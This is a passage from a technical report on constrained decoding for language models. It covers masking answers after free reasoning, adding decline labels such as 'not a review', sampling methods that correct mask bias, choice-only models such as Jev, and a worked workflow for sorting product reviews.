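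A single call can also include free reasoning followed by a masked answer, but the software needs a rule for when to start the mask. A grammar that permits any text followed by a valid answer does not work. *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026) proves that such a mask blocks only the end of the reply, because every token can continue "any text". In the paper's early experiments, models that had not given a valid answer kept writing until they reached the length limit.

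One simple solution is to let the model finish, delete the marker that ends its reply, and then force "The answer is:" followed by a valid answer. In one example, a model correctly concluded that someone could make 576 hash browns out of 96 potatoes. A program that takes the last number in the reply would record 96, but the forced ending gave 576.

*Thinking Before Constraining* describes a similar method that uses trigger tokens. The model writes freely until it produces one, and the mask then forces a short JSON object containing the answer. One version starts the mask at an opening brace or at the end of the reply, and another starts it only at the end. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K with no worked examples in the prompt.

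| Model | Mask on the whole reply | Mask from a brace or the end | Mask from the end only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.5 | 73.4 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.2 | 79.1 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6 | 65.8 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.7 | 61.9 | 93.4 |

Starting the mask at a brace was worse than masking the whole reply. Mathematical notation often contains braces, so the mask probably started while the model was still working out its answer. The JSON object for the whole reply had a field for reasoning, but the object that followed a trigger had room only for the answer. Llama 3 8B scored 77.9 per cent with either trigger. The choice of trigger also made little difference on classification tasks, so a developer who tests only on those could miss the fault.

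Waiting for the end of the reply usually added only 5 to 20 tokens and needed no second model. It often beat using a separate, larger model to extract the answer from the same reasoning. The masked step can still miscopy the answer. In one case the free text ended with "$52,500" and the JSON contained "52". In another, the text gave 0 and the JSON gave 30. Both free-text answers were already wrong, but the same error could corrupt a correct one, so the program should check that the two answers match.

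The evidence is mixed on whether one call is enough. When Reddy and colleagues masked only the final answer of a small reasoning model, its MATH500 score fell by 12 points. When they instead passed the same model's draft to Qwen2.5-1.5B for conversion, the score fell by only 0.6 points. The second setup also changed which model wrote the final answer, so the separate call may not explain the smaller loss.

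### Provide a valid way to decline

A draft doesn't help if none of the options fits. Suppose the model writes "This is a question about delivery times", and the masked step then permits only "positive" and "negative". The model has to output one of these labels even though it has explained in its draft why neither applies. The valid set needs another entry, such as "not a review".

Several specific labels are often more useful than a single "cannot answer" option. A shop would send a delivery question to customer service, but might want to label a review "mixed" if it praises the camera and criticises the battery. If the model declines to answer for some other reason, a person may need to read the text.

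Adding these labels raises the valid share, because replies previously outside the set now count as valid. It also improves the result, because the program now receives refusals as refusals. But a high share no longer means that the model was likely to answer "positive" or "negative", so the program should record the probability of each new label separately.

A refusal channel in a commercial interface solves only part of the problem. OpenAI's refusal field, for example, is for requests that the model declines as unsafe. A question about delivery times is safe, so the schema still needs a label for it. The program should also check the refusal field before looking for an answer. To test another service, a developer can turn on a schema and send a request that the model reliably declines in free text. The service might return a marked refusal, text that breaks the schema or an ordinary label.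 If it returns an ordinary label, the program cannot detect refusals.

The main risk is that the model will use the new option too often. In the study of values by Mahajan and colleagues, some models answered "equal" or "depends" every time they could. Those may have been sensible answers to abstract questions, but a classifier that always chose such an option would be of little use.

Even modest overuse of a "no valid answer" label matters when most items have an answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are not reviews, and the model labels 90 per cent of them "not a review", along with 10 per cent of the real reviews. It will use the label correctly 45 times and wrongly 95 times, so about two thirds of the messages with that label will be real reviews.

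A developer can check whether the model overuses the refusal option by testing it on items that have a right label and items that do not, and reporting separately how often the model chooses the option in each group. If the model overuses it, the developer can state in the prompt when the option applies and include an example of a difficult review that should still get an ordinary label. The program can also require a high probability before it accepts a refusal, and send borderline cases to a person. Removing the option would again force the model to choose a label when none fits.

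### Correct for masking one step at a time

Sometimes the model gives a valid first token a high probability but is unlikely to finish the option it begins, as with "No refund" in the earlier example of sorting emails. If the list is short, the software can calculate the probability of every complete option and pick the most probable one. Large lists and grammars need a sampler that draws valid texts in proportion to the model's probabilities.

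Rejection sampling exactly preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid answers. The model writes complete replies without a mask, and the software discards invalid replies until it gets a valid one. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the whole-option valid share. That is about 8 for the refund example, where the share is 0.12, 25 for a share of 0.04, and 200 billion for a share of five trillionths.

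Adaptive samplers, such as the one by Park and colleagues, learn from their own earlier outputs, and this learning can take many samples. The tests in *The Parser Already Knows* limited that sampler to 100 samples per grammar because running it until it converged would have taken too much computation.

*The Parser Already Knows* proposes training a correction in advance. The language model generates 1,000 texts for each grammar, and a small statistical model learns from them how often each kind of step leads to a valid text. During generation, the software multiplies each permitted token's probability by the predicted chance of a valid ending and rescales the results.

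In the earlier example with 17 equally likely binary strings, the ideal correction changes the probabilities of 0 and 1 at the first position from one half each to 1/17 and 16/17. In tests on several grammars, the best version of the method reduced the divergence from the correct distribution by a factor of up to 113 compared with a mask, and added almost no delay. The divergence measures how closely the output matches the model's probabilities, not whether the answers are right.

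Sequential Monte Carlo sampling builds several partial texts, called particles, at once. After each token, the software gives more weight to the particles that better match the target distribution, then copies some and drops others. With enough particles, the results approach the target distribution. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) improved the method with globally constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would make it impossible to finish a valid text within the length limit. An ordinary mask lacks this check, so it can let the model keep opening brackets until there is no room left to close them.

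A probabilistic version adds a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model trained to imitate the language model, to quickly estimate the chance of a valid ending. Dang and colleagues tested all three methods by having Llama 3.1 8B write database queries and JSON function calls. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs and the slowdown per token compared with unmasked generation.

| Method | Function calls, 1 particle | Function calls, 16 particles | Database queries, 1 particle | Database queries, 8 particles | Slowdown per token |
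|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 66.4 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 67.2 | 1.08 times |
| Globally constrained | – | – | 59.0 | 69.0 | 1.10 times |
| Probabilistic version | 66.5 | 71.6 | 56.2 | 69.1 | 3.1 to 10.2 times |

Adding particles helped more than improving the mask did, but each particle is another text to generate. With one particle, both new methods did slightly worse than the ordinary mask on database queries. The clearest gain was in validity. With four particles, about 5 per cent of the function calls generated with the ordinary mask were invalid, while the globally constrained methods produced no invalid calls. The global check adds almost nothing to the running time, so it is worthwhile for long JSON outputs even if the accuracy gain is small.

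None of these samplers can help with the review that has a valid share of 0.04. Its labels are one token each, so the mask already gives the correct conditional probabilities. Rejection sampling would give the same probabilities, but it would take about 25 attempts per label and discard about 24 replies, some of which might say that the text is a question about delivery times. All these samplers are designed to reproduce what the model would say given that it replies with a label, so even a more accurate one discards the information in the other replies, as the mask does. If that information is useful, the developer would do better to read those replies.

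### Models that only choose

Some developers have started to build models that only choose among options. Typesafe AI released one, Jev, in early access on 15 September 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a developer can send several questions about the same data in one request, and Jev evaluates each one independently and in parallel. In the company's customer-support example, Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, but ordinary code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit, which restricts the damage a wrong choice can do.

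Jev's main advantage is speed. *Jev means structured output is interesting again* (Goedecke, 2026) gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with a couple of seconds for ordinary language models. Goedecke argues that an ordinary model could achieve much the same by starting from a prewritten JSON opening and generating one masked token. He also disputes the developers' claim that Jev is immune to hallucination, because it can still choose the wrong option. Jev can't reason before it answers, so he expects it to be about as capable as ordinary models that answer without reasoning.

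InsiderLLM's *Jev Mode on a 3090* tested an open-source imitation of Jev. Qwen3.6-27B sorted 47 messages by assigning one of four labels in each of three fields. It got all three fields right on 21 messages when it chose the labels directly and on 23 when it wrote them as JSON, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing was 1.3 times faster than writing roughly four tokens and 5.5 times faster than writing roughly fifty. All 47 chosen answers were valid, compared with 46 of the written ones.

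The test supports using this method to save time, but not to improve accuracy. It does not show how accurate Jev is, since Typesafe AI trained Jev specifically for such choices. A model that can return only the listed options gives no free text to compare with its choice, so its developers and users cannot measure a valid share in the usual way. They need to include an option for items that fit none of the others and test whether the model uses it correctly.

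### Sorting the two reviews

The two product reviews from the start of the report show how to combine these remedies. Both have the forced label "negative". Suppose the shop has already corrected its prompt, and the valid shares are still 0.04 for one review and 0.96 for the other.

The shop can accept the label for the review with a valid share of 0.96, because other wordings could not change the order of the labels. The label may still be wrong, since "positive" has nearly a quarter of the total probability. That risk is acceptable for a product statistic, but if the label triggered an automatic refund, the shop might want a person to check it.

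For the review with a valid share of 0.04, the shop should run the model again and let it reason before it answers, because the most probable opening, "This", does not show what the model would have written next. The model writes three short drafts without a mask, and after each draft a masked step chooses "positive", "negative", "mixed" or "not a review".

| What the drafts say | Labels from the masked step | Action |
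|---|---|---|
| The review is negative | All "negative" | Accept "negative" |
| The customer likes the camera but not the battery | All "mixed" | Accept "mixed" |
| The text is a question about delivery | All "not a review" | Send to customer service |
| The review is negative | One or more "positive" | Pass to a person, because a label contradicts its draft |
| The drafts disagree | Different labels | Pass to a person |

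The valid share will probably be high after each draft, but that is not independent evidence that the label is right. A draft that wrongly concludes "this review is negative" makes the label "negative" just as probable as a correct draft would. Agreement between separate drafts is somewhat better evidence, though the model can make the same mistake in all three. The shop should retry only once, because generating drafts until they agree would be a slower way of forcing an answer.

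Retrying only the items with a low valid share saves tokens. If 80 of 1,000 reviews have a low share and each draft takes 150 tokens, three drafts for each of those 80 take 36,000 tokens, compared with 450,000 for three drafts for every review. The shop could use some of the money saved to have a person check a random sample of the accepted labels.
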